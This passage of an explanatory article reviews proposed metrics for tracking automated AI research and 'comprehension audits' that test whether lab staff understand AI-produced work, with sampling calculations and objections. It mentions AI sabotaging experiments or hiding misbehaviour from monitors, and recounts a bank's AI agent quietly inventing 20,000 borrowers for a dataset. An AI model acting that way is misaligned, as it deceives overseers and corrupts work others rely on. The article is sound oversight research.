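Chan and colleagues propose 14 metrics that labs, governments and outside groups could use to track automated AI research. Some, such as benchmark scores and the share of research spending that goes to computing power, measure progress. The table lists the six most relevant to human oversight.

| Metric | What it would show | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Permission lists | Which actions AI may take with and without a person's approval | A required approval may be a quick click |
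| Surveys on major decisions | How much AI influenced choices such as launching a training run, and how people oversaw it | Researchers may play down AI's role |
| Time tracking | How long researchers spend reviewing AI's work | Hours don't show how hard anyone was concentrating |
| Subversion incidents | How often AI tries to sabotage experiments or hide misbehaviour in real work | A low count may mean the monitoring is poor |
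| Reviews of past defects | How many faults AI-written work contained, by how closely people checked it | Existing checks may be better at finding human mistakes |
| Red-teaming of oversight | How often a lab's safeguards catch an AI told to sabotage research | An AI following orders to cheat may behave differently from one that cheats unprompted |

Chan and colleagues think the first three are the easiest for companies to start with. They recommend that governments set up confidential reporting and perhaps publish only industry-wide totals, because figures on subversion or major decisions could embarrass a company or reveal its strategy.

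The metrics are most useful together. If researchers spent half as long reviewing AI's work, the work might simply have improved. But if the number of serious defects also doubled, that explanation would be hard to believe.

Bodkin and colleagues object that the metrics include no thresholds at which a lab should stop. Several also reveal a problem only after it has happened. A lab could partly fix this by setting limits in advance, for example by committing to suspend unattended overnight runs if its safeguards caught less than 90% of planted sabotage. But any such number would be somewhat arbitrary, and the test would mostly assess the monitoring software, not the people.

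### How a comprehension audit works

Bodkin and colleagues propose comprehension audits, in which labs test whether the staff responsible for a piece of research can explain it. If none of them can, the lab would have to stop using or releasing the work.

The auditors, ideally outsiders embedded in the lab, first choose a "contribution", such as a finished experiment, a new dataset or a change to the training method. It may include hundreds of agent runs. The auditors study the code, results and records before telling the team about their choice. The lab then proposes which of the people responsible will attend a meeting, and the auditors can insist on others who played an important part. The meeting takes place at short notice and lasts up to about 90 minutes.

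It resembles the oral exam for a doctorate. Staff can use software, including AI, to find and display their work, but not to analyse it or answer the questions. They don't each have to know everything, but for every important question at least one of them must be able to answer. The depth required depends on the subject:

- They need a thorough understanding of the design, how the software behaves and how they made decisions along the way, including which data they used and why.
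- They need to be familiar with the main findings and how they analysed the results.
- They don't have to explain why the trained model behaves as it does internally, beyond what is generally known in the field.

The auditors are looking for what people understood when they approved the work. If someone learned an answer afterwards, they have to say so.

The engineer approved the bank's network after reading about "extra data for sparse groups". The auditor would ask where that data came from. If the engineer said it came from the bank's records, the auditor could point to the agent's log and ask about the 20,000 borrowers that a language model invented. The choice of data was central to the project, so the team would probably fail unless a colleague had known about it. A second AI system that had read the log couldn't answer on the team's behalf.

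A team can pass, pass on the condition that it fixes a smaller gap by a deadline, or fail. It fails if it has even one critical gap. The lab must then pause the release of every system that depends on the work, including for internal use, until the auditors confirm that the team has fixed the problem. A senior executive is responsible for making sure the problem is fixed. If the same part of the company keeps failing, it loses its authority to release anything, and the lab must withdraw the affected releases.

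Staff can appeal to a review board, but the restrictions stay in place during the appeal. If the meeting doesn't happen in time, the work is on hold until it does, so a team can't avoid failing by putting the meeting off.

Bodkin and colleagues suggest that if the only person who understood an important system leaves a lab, the lab should give those who still work on it about two months to learn it.

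### How many audits a lab needs

Auditors can't examine everything, so they would take a sample. Suppose a fraction *f* of all contributions would fail an audit. The chance that one chosen at random passes is 1 − *f*, and the chance that *n* of them all pass is (1 − *f*)^*n*. The chance of finding at least one failure is therefore:

$$1-(1-f)^n$$

If a quarter of contributions would fail an audit, 17 audits have a just over 99% chance (1 − 0.75^17) of finding at least one failure. The table's second column is calculated from the formula, and the last two columns come from Bodkin and colleagues.

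| Share of work that would fail | Chance that 17 audits find a failure | Audits for a 90% chance | Audits for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 58% | 45 | 90 |
| 10% | 83% | 22 | 44 |
| 25% | 99% | 9 | 17 |

Seventeen audits a quarter would therefore probably catch a widespread loss of understanding but could easily miss an occasional one. Even if all 17 teams passed, the lab could be 95% confident only that fewer than about 16% of its contributions would fail an audit.

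The formula also assumes that the auditors recognise every failure. If they missed half, the 99% would drop to about 90%. A small sample also misses most failures. If 125 of a lab's 500 contributions in a quarter would fail, 17 random audits would find about four of them on average. The other 121 would go ahead unless the lab took the four as a warning and looked further. Auditors can improve their odds by also picking work that looks risky, such as a large change that nobody commented on, but they need to keep some random audits to measure the trend.

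### Objections to the audits

Cost is probably the weakest objection. Bodkin and colleagues estimate that a three-month pilot with 22 audits would take about 1,000 hours of auditors' time and 150 hours of staff time, excluding the work of giving auditors access. Even at $500 an hour, that is less than $600,000. A failed audit could cost far more if it delayed an important model, although a lab should want to know if nobody understands part of that model. It may be hard to find auditors who are expert enough to question frontier researchers and don't already work for a lab.

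Staff could cram for the meeting, perhaps with help from the same AI that did the work. The short notice makes this harder, and auditors can compare answers with records from when staff approved the work. Repeated follow-up questions should also expose someone who has memorised a summary, but a talented engineer with two free days might learn enough to pass. Somebody would then at least understand the work, but only the small share that the auditors picked.

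Auditors may also go easy on a lab that pays them or controls their access. Bodkin and colleagues propose a review board to oversee the auditors, and say mandatory audits by outsiders the lab can't choose would be a strong safeguard. An internal audit team would be easier to set up, but also much easier to pressure before a big release.

Competition is the most serious problem. A lab that paused after a failed audit could fall behind one that had no audits, so each lab has a reason to weaken its standards. Bodkin and colleagues reply that labs also benefit from understanding their own systems, and that Anthropic's and OpenAI's agreements with evaluators show some competition on safety. But a lab gives up much less by letting evaluators in than by letting them stop a release. Bodkin and colleagues accept that the best solution would be a legal requirement for all competing labs, though this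 would still leave out labs in other countries.

Bodkin and colleagues want humans to keep understanding the work until a lab can make a strong case that AI review is safe enough without it. They note that Recursive, which is trying to automate the whole process, itself calls safety an open research problem. The audits and automated checks can't replace each other. Automated checks already catch far more dangerous commands than people do, so some people would question whether humans need to understand the work at all. But while a monitor might have blocked a dangerous command from the bank's agent, inventing borrowers to fill out a dataset wouldn't have looked dangerous.

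Nobody has piloted a comprehension audit yet. The proposed pilot would have no power to stop work, and would mainly test whether two auditors agree on their grades and can finish in the time available. Bodkin and colleagues acknowledge that if nearly every team passed, the pilot couldn't show whether staff understand their work or the audit is too easy. One way to find out would be to secretly include a few teams that had only read an AI-written summary of somebody else's project. If those teams also passed, the audit would be too easy.
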